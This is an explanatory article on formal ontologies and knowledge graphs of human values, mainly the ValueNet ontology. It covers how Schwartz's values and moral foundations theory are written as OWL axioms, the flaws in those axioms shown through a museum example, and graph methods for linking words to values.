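# Knowledge graphs and ontologies of human values for machine reasoning

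## What is an ontology or knowledge graph of human values?

An ontology of human values is a formal vocabulary for values such as security, fairness and loyalty. A value here is a general idea of what is desirable that people use to judge actions and situations. The ontology lists values as classes, names the relations between them, and uses logical axioms to define how the classes and relations connect. A knowledge graph of human values is a collection of facts, usually expressed in such a vocabulary, such as the fact that the word "dictatorship" is a sign of oppression. Researchers build these resources so that programs can find values in text and reason about them, and they mostly take their lists of values from psychology.

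The most developed example is the ValueNet ontology. *Basic Human Values and Moral Foundations Theory in ValueNet Ontology* (De Giorgis, Gangemi and Damiano, 2022) presents the parts of it that cover the two psychological theories that most work in this field relies on. Other researchers gave the same name to an unrelated dataset for dialogue systems, so a search for "ValueNet" will find both.

De Giorgis and colleagues use the example sentence "We are organizing a protest against dictatorship". No word in it names a value, yet a human reader sees at once that liberty is at stake, and probably respect for authority as well. To infer this, a program needs the information that "protest" here means a public act of opposition rather than a runner's complaint to the judges, that dictatorships oppress people, that oppression is the breach of liberty, and that "against" sets the protesters in opposition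 to the dictatorship. The ValueNet software supplies part of this information by linking "protest" to subversion and "dictatorship" to oppression. Both labels name moral breaches, so a program also needs the relation between oppression and liberty to infer that the speakers stand for liberty.

### From word lists to ontologies

The simplest resource for detecting values in text is a word list. De Giorgis's doctoral thesis, *Ethics in the Flesh* (2023), describes the best-known one, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, whose makers searched thesauri by hand for words associated with each moral value and its violation. A program can use such a list to count matches and report that a speech contains, say, nine loyalty words. But because it matches only strings of letters, it can't distinguish a runner's protest from a crowd's. The list also doesn't record how its headings relate to one another.

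A taxonomy arranges values from broad to narrow. Protecting nature is a kind of universalism, and universalism is a kind of self-transcendence, so a program that finds the narrow value in a text can also label the text with the broader ones. The program cannot infer from the taxonomy that the text is in tension with the pursuit of wealth, because the taxonomy's only relation is "is a kind of".

Knowledge graphs allow any number of relations and can link values to existing resources. An important one is WordNet, a lexical database of English. It resembles a thesaurus, but, as De Giorgis points out, it connects senses of words rather than strings, and it labels the relation between them, such as part and whole or broader and narrower. A builder can therefore link subversion to one sense of "protest" without linking it to the sense that covers a runner's complaint.

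An ontology, in Tom Gruber's definition as quoted by De Giorgis, provides the classes, attributes and relationships for modelling a domain, along with rules for using them in a logically consistent way. De Giorgis acknowledges that experts still disagree about where a knowledge graph ends and an ontology begins. He offers a workable distinction in which the ontology is the model of the domain and the knowledge graph is the data that people organise with it.

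The unit of such data is the triple, one fact made of a subject, a relation and an object. Here are four, in simplified notation:

- Liberty – *is a* – Value
- Oppression – *is a* – Violation
- Liberty – *opposed to* – Oppression
- dictatorship – *triggers* – Oppression

In RDF, the standard format for triples, each entity has a web identifier. Two teams that use the same identifier for liberty refer to the same entry, even if they use different words for it.

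The ValueNet ontology also contains an axiom that makes "opposed to" symmetric, so if A is opposed to B, then B is opposed to A. A reasoner is a program that derives the logical consequences of axioms and detects contradictions. From this axiom and the third triple, it derives a fifth triple that nobody entered, that Oppression is opposed to Liberty. If the builders had added an axiom that nothing is both a Value and a Violation, and someone then entered Oppression as a Value, the reasoner would report a contradiction.

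People retrieve facts from knowledge graphs with SPARQL, the standard query language for them. A SPARQL query is essentially a triple with a gap in it. The query "Oppression – *opposed to* – ?" finds nothing among the four triples above, because the only relevant one says that Liberty is opposed to Oppression. After the reasoner adds the reverse triple, the same query returns Liberty. A query can also chain two patterns, to find what "dictatorship" triggers and then what that is opposed to. This connects a word in the protest sentence to the value that the sentence never mentions.

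Symmetry is a very simple axiom. For richer ones, builders use OWL, the standard web language for ontologies, in which a class is a set of things and a restriction says what its members must be like. Two restrictions do most of the work. Suppose that a builder wants self-transcendence, the concern for others above oneself, to have a social focus:

- "focus *some* SocialFocus" requires at least one focus that is social, but leaves room for a personal focus besides.
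- "focus *only* SocialFocus" rules out every other kind of focus, but something with no focus at all would satisfy it.

De Giorgis and colleagues write both for self-transcendence, so a reasoner can conclude that any situation in that class has a social focus and no other. But it will not conclude from one recorded social focus that a situation has no personal focus, because OWL reasoners treat anything unstated as unknown rather than false.

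A sentence can involve a value without naming it. The ValueNet ontology handles such cases with frames, a notion from the linguist Charles Fillmore. A frame describes a typical situation and the roles of its participants, and certain words evoke it. Cooking, for example, involves a cook, some food, a source of heat and perhaps a container. Feeling ashamed involves a person, the emotion and usually its cause. ValueNet treats each value as a frame, so a killing can count as a case of harm even if the text never uses the word "harm".

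De Giorgis gives the example "The police finally stopped the awful killer" on his project page. His software links "killer" to harm, and "police" to security and authority. The result is plausible, but somebody chose to store the link from "police" to security, and the people at the protest against dictatorship might well dispute it.

### Two theories of what people value

In 1992, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz sought a comprehensive set of values that all societies recognise. He defined values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance, and guide the life of a person or group. He identified ten, and argued that they are likely to be universal because they address needs that people everywhere must meet: the biological needs of individuals, the need for social coordination, and the need for groups to survive and fare well.

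The order of the values matters more than the list. Schwartz arranged them in a circle by how compatible they are when a person tries to act on two of them in one decision. For example, defying authority expresses both self-direction and stimulation, so these are neighbours, but it conflicts with conformity, so conformity lies far from self-direction. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values. In both versions, the values fall into four higher-order groups that form two opposed pairs.

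| Higher-order group | Ten values (1992) | Nineteen values (2012) | Opposed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation, hedonism (shared with self-enhancement) | self-direction of thought, self-direction of action, stimulation, hedonism (still shared) | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power | achievement, power through dominance, power through resources, face (on the border with conservation) | Self-transcendence |
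| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, interpersonal conformity, humility (on the border with self-transcendence) | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence, universalism | caring, dependability, concern for all people, protection of nature, tolerance | Self-enhancement |

The finer division is useful in practice, because a program that represents security as a single value would miss differences between personal and societal security. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study from Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who cared strongly about societal security tended to expect bad consequences from immigration, while concern for personal security did not predict that expectation.

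Schwartz and colleagues tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in 10 countries. Their analyses supported the distinctions between the values and largely supported their predicted order around the circle. The evidence for the order came from multidimensional scaling, which plots survey answers as points on a map, with closely related ones near each other. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle caution that this technique is biased toward showing circles. The opposition between the groups also has support beyond these maps. In survey data from 104 countries, openness to change correlates negatively with conservation, and self-transcendence with self-enhancement, as expected. Schwartz (2022) goes further and calls conflicts between some single values, such as power and universalism or tradition and hedonism, near-universal.

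Two features of the theory make it difficult to represent faithfully in OWL. Schwartz has always held that the circle is a continuum, like the circle of colours, and that any division of it into separate values is to some degree arbitrary. OWL classes, however, don't allow partial membership. Schwartz and colleagues also warn in a footnote that the distances between values may be unequal, so opposite values in the drawing are not necessarily those most strongly in conflict. An axiom stating that each group conflicts with the one across the circle keeps the broad pattern but omits this qualification.

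Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed, starts from moral judgment. It proposes that evolution gave human beings several innate psychological systems for quick reactions of approval and disapproval, on which each culture then builds its own virtues and institutions. The theory describes what people moralise about and does not endorse it. De Giorgis and colleagues use a version with six foundations, each of which pairs a value with its violation:

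- care and harm, which grew out of attachment and empathy;
- fairness and cheating, out of reciprocal altruism;
- loyalty and betrayal, out of life in clans and families;
- authority and subversion, out of the hierarchies of primate groups;
- sanctity (also known as purity) and degradation, out of disgust;
- liberty and oppression, out of solidarity and the experience of unjustified violence or restriction.

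The list of moral foundations has kept changing. According to Landy and Bartels (2018), the earliest version, from 2004, had four foundations, and loyalty was added later. Liberty was added after that, and its status remains unsettled; *Do Binding Moral Foundations Predict a Hypothetical Moral Behavior?*, for example, gives the number of foundations as "five (or six)". In 2023 some of the theory's developers split fairness into equality and proportionality, which makes six foundations without liberty. An ontology that contains the older six records the theory at one date, and somebody has to decide whether to revise it.

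Schwartz's theory and moral foundations theory both contain opposites, but of different kinds, and a modeller who overlooks this will get bad inferences. In Schwartz's theory, the opposites are motivations that pull a person in different directions, such as self-direction and conformity, and a decent person may care about both. In moral foundations theory, the opposites are a value and its breach, such as fairness and cheating, and nobody holds up cheating as an ideal. A program that finds harm in a text may therefore infer that someone thinks something has gone wrong. If it finds conformity, it may infer a likely tension with self-direction, but not wrongdoing.

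Each theory also leaves out something the other provides. Schwartz's circle includes tradition and the values that compete with it, but not the desecration of a tradition. The six pairs do not show in general which foundations conflict. In the protest sentence, "subversion" and "oppression" come from two different pairs, and nothing in the pairs indicates that people who resist oppression will often have to subvert an authority.

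De Giorgis and colleagues apply both theories to an imagined museum visit. Two visitors look at Andrea Gastaldi's painting of Pietro Micca, an Italian patriot who died when he blew up a tunnel to keep enemy soldiers out. One visitor is proud of him, and the other thinks no country is worth such a sacrifice. With the Schwartz classes, the proud visitor's patriotism counts as societal security and caring, and the other visitor's self-preservation counts as self-direction of action. The reasoner derives that patriotism has a social focus and self-preservation a personal one. Both are values a person might hold, but they are in tension. With the moral foundations classes, the liberty of Italy counts as liberty and Micca's sacrifice counts as harm, the opposite of care, so one visitor sees a value upheld and the other sees a value breached.

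The example also shows how much the result depends on how a person first classifies the values. Schwartz and colleagues define self-direction of action as the freedom to determine one's own actions, and personal security as safety in one's immediate environment. Self-preservation surely fits personal security better. But personal security belongs to conservation, as does the societal security in the proud visitor's patriotism. If self-preservation were reclassified as personal security, the reasoner would still derive a difference in focus between the two visitors, but no clash between conservation and openness to change.

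### Where the idea came from

*A Universal Moral Grammar (UMG) Ontology* (Debellis, 2019) represented ethics in OWL somewhat before the ValueNet ontology did. It builds on the work of followers of the linguist Noam Chomsky, who suspect that humans have an innate moral grammar much as they have an innate grammar for language. The ontology represents choices under the golden rule, utilitarianism and moral foundations theory, and covers 40 scenarios from the literature, including the trolley problem. Debellis planned to connect it to AI agents to give them moral guidelines and boundaries.

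Debellis makes a good case that formal work of this kind exposes vagueness. He observes that utilitarianism seems obvious until one tries to state exactly what it maximises. His claim that the ontology also resolves Hume's problem of deriving an "ought" from an "is" is much less convincing. A reasoner derives only what follows from its axioms, so it can derive an "ought" only if the axioms already contain one.

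Debellis's was the only attempt at an ontology of values that De Giorgis knew of, but he decided not to reuse it. One of his complaints is that Debellis did not align it with any foundational ontology, which is a general model of basic categories such as object, event and process. Another is that its classes do not show which theory they come from. Debellis lists Evil, Fair, Utility and Truth together as moral values, although "fair" is an adjective among nouns and utility looks more like something that plays a part in a situation involving values than a value itself. De Giorgis had reason to look for faults because he was building an alternative, but his complaints are specific and anyone can check them.

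The ValueNet ontology also draws on the long history of frames in artificial intelligence, where Marvin Minsky used the term and Roger Schank and Robert Abelson developed the similar notion of scripts. De Giorgis and colleagues built the ontology as an extension of Framester, an existing large graph that joins WordNet, the frame catalogue FrameNet, the Wikipedia-derived fact base DBpedia and other resources. They did this work for SPICE, an EU-funded museum project, which is why the worked example takes place in an art gallery.

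People build these graphs in part to make value detection explainable. Every label that a graph-based detector assigns comes from a stored link, so a user can see that "police" produced "security" and object to it. De Giorgis calls his detector fully explainable and connects this with the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI. The claim is fair, though a traceable label can still be wrong.

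Builders also want a shared vocabulary, and they need one. De Giorgis mentions a count from the 1980s that found 180 different conceptions of what a value is. The ValueNet ontology has a general class for values and puts each theory's own notion of value beneath it. Researchers can then apply several theories to the same text and keep track of which conclusion came from which theory.

An ontology also lets a machine infer a connection from oppression to liberty, which a word list cannot do. De Giorgis notes that psychologists write their theories in ordinary language, which may be incomplete or even inconsistent, and that every stage of turning a theory into axioms adds something of the modeller's own understanding. He therefore considers the finished ontology a translation and an approximation of the original theory.

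## How is a psychological theory of values written as logical axioms?

A modeller who turns a theory of values into an ontology has to settle questions that the psychologists could leave open. De Giorgis sorts these questions into four levels: which foundational ontology to use, which version of the theory to follow, which logical language to write the axioms in, and matters of style, such as how many classes to define. He uses DOLCE as his foundational ontology, which draws on linguistics and cognitive science to model common-sense categories. Although first-order logic can express more, he chose OWL so that his ontology could connect with existing resources on the web.

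In the ValueNet ontology, a module called ValueCore defines what a value is in general, and each psychological theory has its own module.

### Values and their cases

Bilsky and Schwartz observed in 1994 that values appear in particular situations but are not limited to them. De Giorgis therefore models a value separately from its cases, using a pattern called description and situation. A description is a schema that defines roles, and a situation is a concrete case. The situation satisfies the description if its parts fill the roles. In ValueCore, each value is a description, and each event that involves the value is a situation.

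De Giorgis uses a killing as an example. The event has a killer and a victim, so it satisfies the description of killing. It is also a case of harm, so it satisfies that description. One event can satisfy any number of descriptions from different theories, and adding another does not require changing the record of the event.

The pattern also helps because a triple connects only two things, and a judgment usually involves more. If a museum visitor approves of a soldier's sacrifice because it was patriotic, the judgment involves the visitor, the sacrifice, a value (patriotism) and a verdict (approval). A builder can treat the judgment as an entity and link it to each of the four with a separate triple.

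ValueCore has three kinds of value situation:

- *Recognition*: someone notes that a value is present in some context.
- *Commitment*: someone commits to a value.
- *Appraisal*: someone judges a situation by a value.

People often recognise a value without committing to it, as a historian might with loyalty among pirates. A program that does not distinguish recognition from commitment will attribute to people values that they only mention.

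DOLCE classifies descriptions as social objects, so a value belongs to the same category as a norm or a plan. De Giorgis and colleagues accordingly think of values as schemas of social norms, which communities accept and enforce. Someone who thinks cruelty would be wrong even if every community accepted it will find this view too narrow, but it is good enough for a program that only has to track what people value.

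### One name for a class and an individual

In this scheme, each value must be both an individual and a class. Treating harm as an individual, a single named thing, lets the modeller state facts about it, such as which theory it comes from. De Giorgis makes it a member of the class of moral foundations values. The modeller also needs harm to be a class, so that killings can be its members and count as cases of harm. OWL 2, the current version of the language, allows the same name to be used for both, which ontologists call punning.

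Punning is more useful for querying the graph than for automated reasoning, because an OWL reasoner treats the individual and the class as two unrelated things that share a name. The reasoner derives that care is opposed to harm from the fact that harm is opposed to care, but it derives nothing about any particular killing. A SPARQL query can connect the killing to care because it matches identifiers. It can find that the killing is a case of harm, then look up what has an "opposed to" link with the same identifier.

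The word "value" also has a broad meaning in ValueCore. De Giorgis places harm under the general class for values, even though harm is a breach of a value. De Giorgis and Damiano, who designed the moral foundations module, note in its online documentation that violations could also be seen as "negative" values. This is convenient for detecting moral content in text, but a query for everything under the general class will return harm along with care. A programmer who wants an agent to promote the values in the results must first filter out the violations.

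### The Schwartz module

De Giorgis and colleagues work from a 2019 version of Schwartz's circle by Giménez and Tamajón, which surrounds the values with rings of broader categories. The module contains classes for:

- 2 attitudes, growth and self-protection;
- 2 focuses, personal and social;
- 4 "third-order" groups, which are conservation, openness to change, self-enhancement and self-transcendence;
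- 12 "second-order" values, probably the original ten plus face and humility;
- 19 "first-order" values, the narrow ones from the 2012 revision.

The two attitudes come from Schwartz's ideas about anxiety. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) explains that people pursue some values, which he calls self-protective, to cope with an uncertain world. They conform to avoid conflict, hold on to tradition and security to preserve the current order, and seek power to control threats. Hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism and benevolence express motives free of anxiety, and he calls them growth values. The focus of a value indicates whose interests it mainly serves.

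Each of the four groups has an axiom that restricts its attitude and focus. Here they are in OWL, with the class names shortened:

```
Conservation SubClassOf:
    (attitude some SelfProtection) and (attitude only SelfProtection)
    and ((focus some Personal) or (focus some Social))

OpennessToChange SubClassOf:
    (attitude some Growth) and (attitude only Growth)
    and (focus some Personal) and (focus only Personal)

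SelfEnhancement SubClassOf:
    ((attitude some Growth) or (attitude some SelfProtection))
    and (focus some Personal) and (focus only Personal)

SelfTranscendence SubClassOf:
    (attitude some Growth) and (attitude only Growth)
    and (focus some Social) and (focus only Social)
```

In plain words:

- Anything in conservation has a self-protective attitude and no attitude of another kind. Its focus can be personal, social or both.
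- Anything in openness to change has a growth attitude and a personal focus, and nothing else of either sort.
- Anything in self-enhancement has a personal focus only, and its attitude can be growth, self-protection or both.
- Anything in self-transcendence has a growth attitude only and a social focus only.

The narrower classes inherit these restrictions. Given a case of societal security, a reasoner derives a self-protective attitude, even though nobody wrote such an axiom for societal security itself.

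The axioms fit some of Schwartz's values better than others. The "or" in the self-enhancement axiom suits achievement, because Schwartz thinks that success can both control anxiety and affirm a person's sense of competence. The same "or" is too loose for power, which he counts as self-protective. The "or" in the conservation axiom suits security, which is on the boundary between personal and social focus because it mainly concerns other people's interests but also regulates how people pursue their own. Schwartz says the same about universalism, but the axiom for self-transcendence, the category that includes universalism, allows only a social focus.

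A further property, "opposing value motivation", represents the opposition across the circle. De Giorgis and colleagues define each group as the class of things that have some opposing motivation in the group across the circle, and none anywhere else. For conservation, this comes to:

```
Conservation EquivalentTo:
    (opposing some OpennessToChange) and (opposing only OpennessToChange)
```

An equivalence works in both directions, so a reasoner can also use it to place new things in the group. However, the definitions are circular. Those of conservation and openness to change refer to each other, and both would remain true if a modeller swapped the two names. Only the attitude and focus axioms distinguish the groups.

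### The moral foundations module

The module for moral foundations theory is much simpler, because the theory consists almost entirely of pairs. Its three main classes are values, violations, and the pairs they form. Each pair has exactly one value and exactly one violation as components. The symmetric relation "opposed to" links the two, and the relation "violates" links a violation to some norm. The module has no attitudes, focuses or groups, and no axioms relating one pair to another.

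"Exactly one" gives less protection against mistakes in the data than a newcomer would expect, because OWL reasoners do not assume that different names stand for different things. If someone enters both fairness and loyalty as the value in a single pair, the reasoner will infer that they are the same thing instead of reporting an error, unless the modeller has also stated that they differ.

The pairs also make it awkward to update the axioms when the theory changes. De Giorgis handles the recent split of fairness into equality and proportionality by making both subclasses of fairness, so cheating is still opposed to fairness as a whole. But a person who does half as much work as the others and takes an equal share breaches proportionality while respecting equality, and a single class for cheating cannot record which of the two was breached.

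### The two visitors in the gallery

De Giorgis and colleagues apply all of this to the two museum visitors who disagree about Pietro Micca's sacrifice. Micca's act is a commitment to a value. Each visitor's interpretation of the act is a recognition that contains Micca's commitment, and each visitor's verdict can be modelled as an appraisal. De Giorgis and colleagues set aside the inferences from ValueCore and focus on the two theory modules.

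With the Schwartz module, the results are as follows:

| | Proud visitor: patriotism | Objecting visitor: self-preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow values | societal security, caring | self-direction of action |
| Groups | conservation, self-transcendence | openness to change |
| Focus | social | personal |
| Attitude | self-protection and growth | growth |
| Opposing motivation | openness to change and self-enhancement | conservation |

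The axioms yield every row except the top one. The narrow values in that row come from stored links between words and values, and the other rows depend on them.

The link between self-preservation and self-direction of action is the doubtful one, since personal security would fit better. In the questionnaire items that Schwartz and colleagues describe, personal security covers avoiding danger and staying healthy, while self-direction of action covers making one's own decisions. The link also makes the reasoner derive that self-preservation is free of anxiety, because openness to change allows only growth attitudes. If the ontology also states that no attitude can be both growth and self-protection, the reasoner will derive that self-preservation is not self-protective.

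The link could be defended if the objecting visitor wants people to choose their own purposes rather than have a country choose for them. That would be self-direction, though "self-preservation" would be a poor name for it. More simply, the visitor, who is in no danger, may just care about Micca. De Giorgis and colleagues describe the same objection as care for Micca's life when they turn to moral foundations theory. In Schwartz's terms, concern for a stranger's welfare belongs to universalism, which the module gives a social focus. Both visitors would then have the same focus, and the example would not show the contrast it is meant to show.

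The axiom for conservation does not specify a focus, so if a modeller moved self-preservation to personal security, the contrast in focus would remain only if personal security had its own restriction on focus. De Giorgis recommends discussing such choices with the original theorists where possible, and it would have been worth asking Schwartz about this one.

Under moral foundations theory, the results are simpler:

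- The liberty of Italy is a case of liberty.
- Micca's sacrifice is a case of harm.
- Care for Micca is a case of care, which is opposed to harm.

The reasoner does not infer from this that the visitors disagree. Liberty is opposed to oppression and harm to care, but no axiom connects liberty with harm. A person reading the output can see that one visitor is pointing to a good result and the other to the harm it involved, but the program has only two separate facts. Even the opposition between this instance of care and this sacrifice needs a stored link or a query because, as with the killing, a fact about harm as an individual does not carry over to cases of harm.

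### Why patriotism breaks the axioms

Patriotism has a more serious problem, and anyone can derive it from the published axioms:

1. Patriotism is a case of societal security, so it belongs to conservation. It therefore has at least one attitude, and all its attitudes are self-protective.
2. Patriotism is also a case of caring, so it belongs to self-transcendence. All its attitudes are therefore growth attitudes.
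3. It follows that every attitude of patriotism is both self-protective and a growth attitude, and that at least one such attitude exists.

In symbols, let *A(p, a)* mean that patriotism *p* has attitude *a*, let *S(a)* mean that *a* is self-protective, and let *G(a)* mean that *a* is a growth attitude. Then:

- from conservation: ∃*a* (*A(p, a)* ∧ *S(a)*) and ∀*a* (*A(p, a)* → *S(a)*)
- from self-transcendence: ∃*a* (*A(p, a)* ∧ *G(a)*) and ∀*a* (*A(p, a)* → *G(a)*)
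- therefore: ∃*a* (*A(p, a)* ∧ *S(a)* ∧ *G(a)*)

Whether this is a contradiction depends on whether a further axiom declares the two attitudes disjoint, meaning that nothing belongs to both. Neither the paper nor De Giorgis's thesis prints such an axiom. The complete module is in a separate OWL file, which may contain one, but this is unconfirmed.

If the attitudes are disjoint, patriotism cannot exist as De Giorgis and colleagues classify it. They treat it as an individual, so adding it makes the whole ontology inconsistent. Every statement follows from an inconsistent ontology, including that oppression is liberty, though in practice a reasoner will usually stop and report the error. If they had made patriotism a class, the problem would be smaller, because the class would just be empty.

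If the attitudes are not declared disjoint, the contradiction disappears, but only their names then express the opposition between growth and self-protection. A modeller could classify anything under both without a reasoner reporting an error. De Giorgis and colleagues report that patriotism has both attitudes and mention no error. This is consistent with an ontology that lacks the disjointness declaration, but it doesn't prove that the declaration is missing.

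The word "only" causes the problem. With "some" alone, patriotism could have one self-protective attitude and another that expresses growth, which is presumably the intended meaning. A modeller could delete "only" from the attitude axioms, but the reasoner could then no longer rule anything out. A better option would be to use the description-and-situation pattern and record two situations. The visitor's concern for Italy's safety would be a case of societal security, and concern for fellow Italians would be a case of caring. The axioms could stay as they are, but the modeller would have to split every mixed motive by hand.

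Mixed motives of this kind are common. Schwartz and colleagues point out that a questionnaire item about keeping loved ones safe mainly measures personal security but also expresses caring. Humility lies on the border between the same two groups as patriotism, and it raises the same problem if a modeller places it in both.

The definitions of opposition have the same flaw. Patriotism belongs to both conservation and self-transcendence, so everything opposed to it must belong to both openness to change and self-enhancement. If a modeller records that self-preservation opposes patriotism, which seems reasonable, the reasoner will infer that self-preservation is a form of self-enhancement. De Giorgis and colleagues describe self-enhancement as the promotion of self-interest, often at the expense of others, but the visitor who thought that Micca should have lived did not express that value.

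Hedonism also causes a problem if a modeller places it under both openness to change and self-enhancement, as Schwartz's theory suggests. The definitions then require an opposing motivation that belongs to both conservation and self-transcendence, and anything in both groups has the same two attitudes as patriotism. If the attitudes are disjoint, no such motivation can exist, so hedonism can have no instances.

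### From a circle to separate classes

These problems arise at the borders between groups, which Schwartz considers to some degree arbitrary. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* points out that psychologists can redraw these borders to suit the aims of each study. In the ontology, what the reasoner derives depends on where each border is drawn.

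The classes also omit the compatibility of neighbouring values, which is half of what the circle represents. The Schwartz module has properties for opposition but none for nearness. Two values in the same group share a superclass, but nothing connects neighbours in different groups.

In the survey data that Schwartz and colleagues examined, the items for self-direction of thought lay nearer to universalism, while those for self-direction of action lay nearer to stimulation. This makes sense, since a curious and independent mind may well be more tolerant of unfamiliar people. In the module, both kinds of self-direction belong to openness to change, so the group axioms give them the same relation to universalism. The axioms also assign self-direction a personal focus and universalism a social one, and the module treats those focuses as opposing. The module therefore represents two neighbours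 on the circle as opposed in focus, and it cannot state that they are otherwise close.

The axioms also leave out each value's distance from the centre of the circle. In the ten-value version, Schwartz places tradition and conformity in the same wedge because they share a broad goal, and puts tradition nearer the edge because it conflicts more strongly with the opposite values. An OWL class either has an opposing motivation or lacks one, so it can't express how strong the conflict is. A modeller could give each value a number for its position on the circle, but a standard OWL reasoner would not calculate distances from the numbers, so another program would have to. A later reasoner called sandra, built on the same description-and-situation pattern, works with vectors for a related reason.

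### Opposition does not pick a winner

Even with a perfect model of the circle, a program could not determine whether Micca was right to light the fuse. The reasoner can derive that two values conflict, but that conclusion does not establish which one a person ought to follow.

In Schwartz's theory, people rank their values by importance, and the trade-off between competing values guides what they do. Two people can hold all ten values and still act differently because they rank them differently. Schwartz adds that people pursue competing values through different acts, at different times and in different settings. For example, someone might defy a manager on Monday and defer to a grandmother on Sunday. A rule that self-direction always outweighs conformity, or the reverse, would fail to predict one of these acts.

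De Giorgis lists ranking by relative importance among the features of values and cites it as a reason to use an ontology, but the four group axioms contain no ranking. The module does include a property for stating that one value is more important than another across cultures, which De Giorgis and colleagues provide in case someone builds such a ranking. That ranking would describe what people tend to care about most. It would not settle a dispute between two particular visitors, and an average preference is a poor argument about what a soldier should have done.

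They also quote the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, for whom the theory of values concerns what would be good, or at least better than its alternative. The module has no axioms for making that comparison. To choose between two courses of action, a program would need, in addition to the ontology, a record of how much the people concerned care about each value and a rule for trading one value against another.

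## How are words and situations linked to values?

In the museum example, the reasoner depended on stored links that placed patriotism and self-preservation under particular values. A program needs thousands of such links to handle ordinary text. De Giorgis and colleagues call the starting point of each link a trigger, which is a word sense, a frame or an encyclopaedia entity that counts as a sign of a value in the graph.

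### From dictionaries to graphs

In 2009, Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek published the Moral Foundations Dictionary, an early collection of links between words and values. Its 324 entries, some of them word stems, cover the virtues and vices of five foundations, plus morality in general.

Hulpuș, Kobbe and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs meet Moral Values*, point out several weaknesses in the dictionary. The stem "subver*" matches political subversion, but also Subversion, a tool programmers use to track versions of their code. The dictionary favours words whose main sense is moral, so its matches are usually right but it misses a lot. It contains only single words and doesn't indicate how strongly each one relates to its heading.

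Later researchers enlarged the Moral Foundations Dictionary. Version 2.0, by Jeremy Frimer and colleagues, has fewer than 50 entries for betrayal and more than 300 each for harm and authority. The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, which Frederic Hopp and colleagues published in 2021, drew on judgments from a crowd of annotators. Both are still lists of words, so neither resolves ambiguity.

*Exploring morality in argumentation* (2020), by Jonathan Kobbe, Ines Rehbein and colleagues, studies which moral values an argument appeals to, as well as which side it takes. According to *Uncovering Values* (2022), by Asprino, De Giorgis and colleagues, Kobbe and colleagues linked the dictionary's entries to WordNet to separate the senses of a word and to extend the vocabulary.

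In the same year, Hulpuș and colleagues examined how well three existing graphs capture the moral foundations. The graphs were WordNet, DBpedia and ConceptNet, which records everyday associations between concepts. The question had practical importance for them because a program that reads "racism leads to crime" can recognise an argument against racism only if it has the information that crime is bad. None of the three graphs contained that information.

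They first linked the dictionary to each graph by hand. For example, they accepted the WordNet sense of "fair" that means just and rejected the one that means a gathering of producers. They linked the 324 entries to 667 WordNet senses, 3,223 ConceptNet concepts and 350 DBpedia entities. These served as seeds for Personalized PageRank, a variant of Google's original algorithm for ranking web pages.

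The algorithm simulates a walker who follows links at random and, at each step, has some chance of jumping back to one of the seeds. A concept's score is the share of time that the walker spends there in the long run. In symbols, let *s* give every seed an equal share and every other concept zero, let *M* hold the probabilities of stepping from one concept to another, and let *α* be the chance of a jump. The scores *r* then satisfy:

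*r* = *αs* + (1 − *α*)*Mr*

Running the walk with the seeds for the virtue of fairness gives every concept in the graph a fairness score. Ten such runs cover the virtue and vice of each of the five foundations.

To test the scores, Hulpuș and colleagues removed one seed at a time and ran the walk again. They counted a success if the removed concept still scored highest for its own class. These are the shares of successes when the walker chooses among all links from a concept with equal probability:

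| What the scores had to identify | Classes | Chance | WordNet | ConceptNet | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation, and whether virtue or vice | 10 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Foundation, or morality in general | 6 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Virtue or vice only | 2 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

They also tried two versions of the walk that account for each link's type, and these changed the overall figures by no more than 0.02.

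ConceptNet's lead is less impressive than it looks. It is the closest of the three graphs to a word list, because it separates a word's senses only by part of speech, and Hulpuș and colleagues merged even those. Their seeds also included several forms of the same word, such as "cares", "cared", "caring" and "careth", which all came from "care*". They ignored direct links between such forms during the test, but the forms probably still share many neighbours, which makes a removed seed easy to place.

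DBpedia's worst result, 0.13 for betrayal, is partly due to the design of the test. Only 15 DBpedia entities served as seeds for betrayal, and many of them were also seeds for other vices. Apostasy, for example, was also a seed for subversion and degradation. When the test removed it from the betrayal seeds, it remained a seed for the other two vices, so it was almost certain to score higher for them.

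The highest-scoring concepts outside the seeds better show what the method can do. In WordNet, the top ten for fairness include "equitable", "nonpartisan" and "democratic". DBpedia yields the civil rights campaigner Coretta Scott King, whom a word list would have missed. But it also puts the national debt of the United States under fairness and an entry on version control under subversion, so the method seems to have reintroduced the programming sense of the word.

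Other mistakes arise because a random walk measures how closely two concepts are connected, and opposites are often closely connected. For example, "loyalty" ranks high for subversion in WordNet, and "bias" and "prejudice" rank high for the virtue of fairness in ConceptNet. Hulpuș and colleagues removed antonym links from ConceptNet to separate virtues from vices, but "prejudice" still counted as a sign of fairness.

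### Filling a trigger graph with QUOKKA

The ValueNet ontology either links a trigger to a value or does not, without giving it a score. Separate modules hold the triggers for moral foundations theory, Schwartz's values, and about 300 everyday values taken from lists on the web. De Giorgis filled all the modules using QUOKKA, a semi-automatic procedure that sends a series of SPARQL queries to Framester, the larger graph that ValueNet extends.

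*That's All Folks* (De Giorgis and Gangemi, 2023) illustrates the procedure with "risk", which appears as a value on two of the web lists. On those lists, it describes people who follow their gut and accept the chance of failure for a large reward.

| Step | Result for "risk" | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a starting word | "risk" | a person |
| 2. Find the frames that any sense of the word evokes | RiskySituation, RunRisk, BeingAtRisk, Daring, Endangering | a query |
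| 3. Select the frames that fit the value | a selection that includes RiskySituation | a person |
| 4. Find the word senses that evoke the selected frames | one sense each of the verbs "risk", "gamble" and "venture", among others | a query |
| 5. Find the matching entries in VerbNet, a lexicon of English verbs and their roles | risk, gamble, venture and others | a query |
| 6. Find related concepts in ConceptNet, and follow their links to encyclopaedias and dictionaries | the DBpedia and Wikidata entries for risk; "risky", "riskful" and "risktaker" from Wiktionary | a query |

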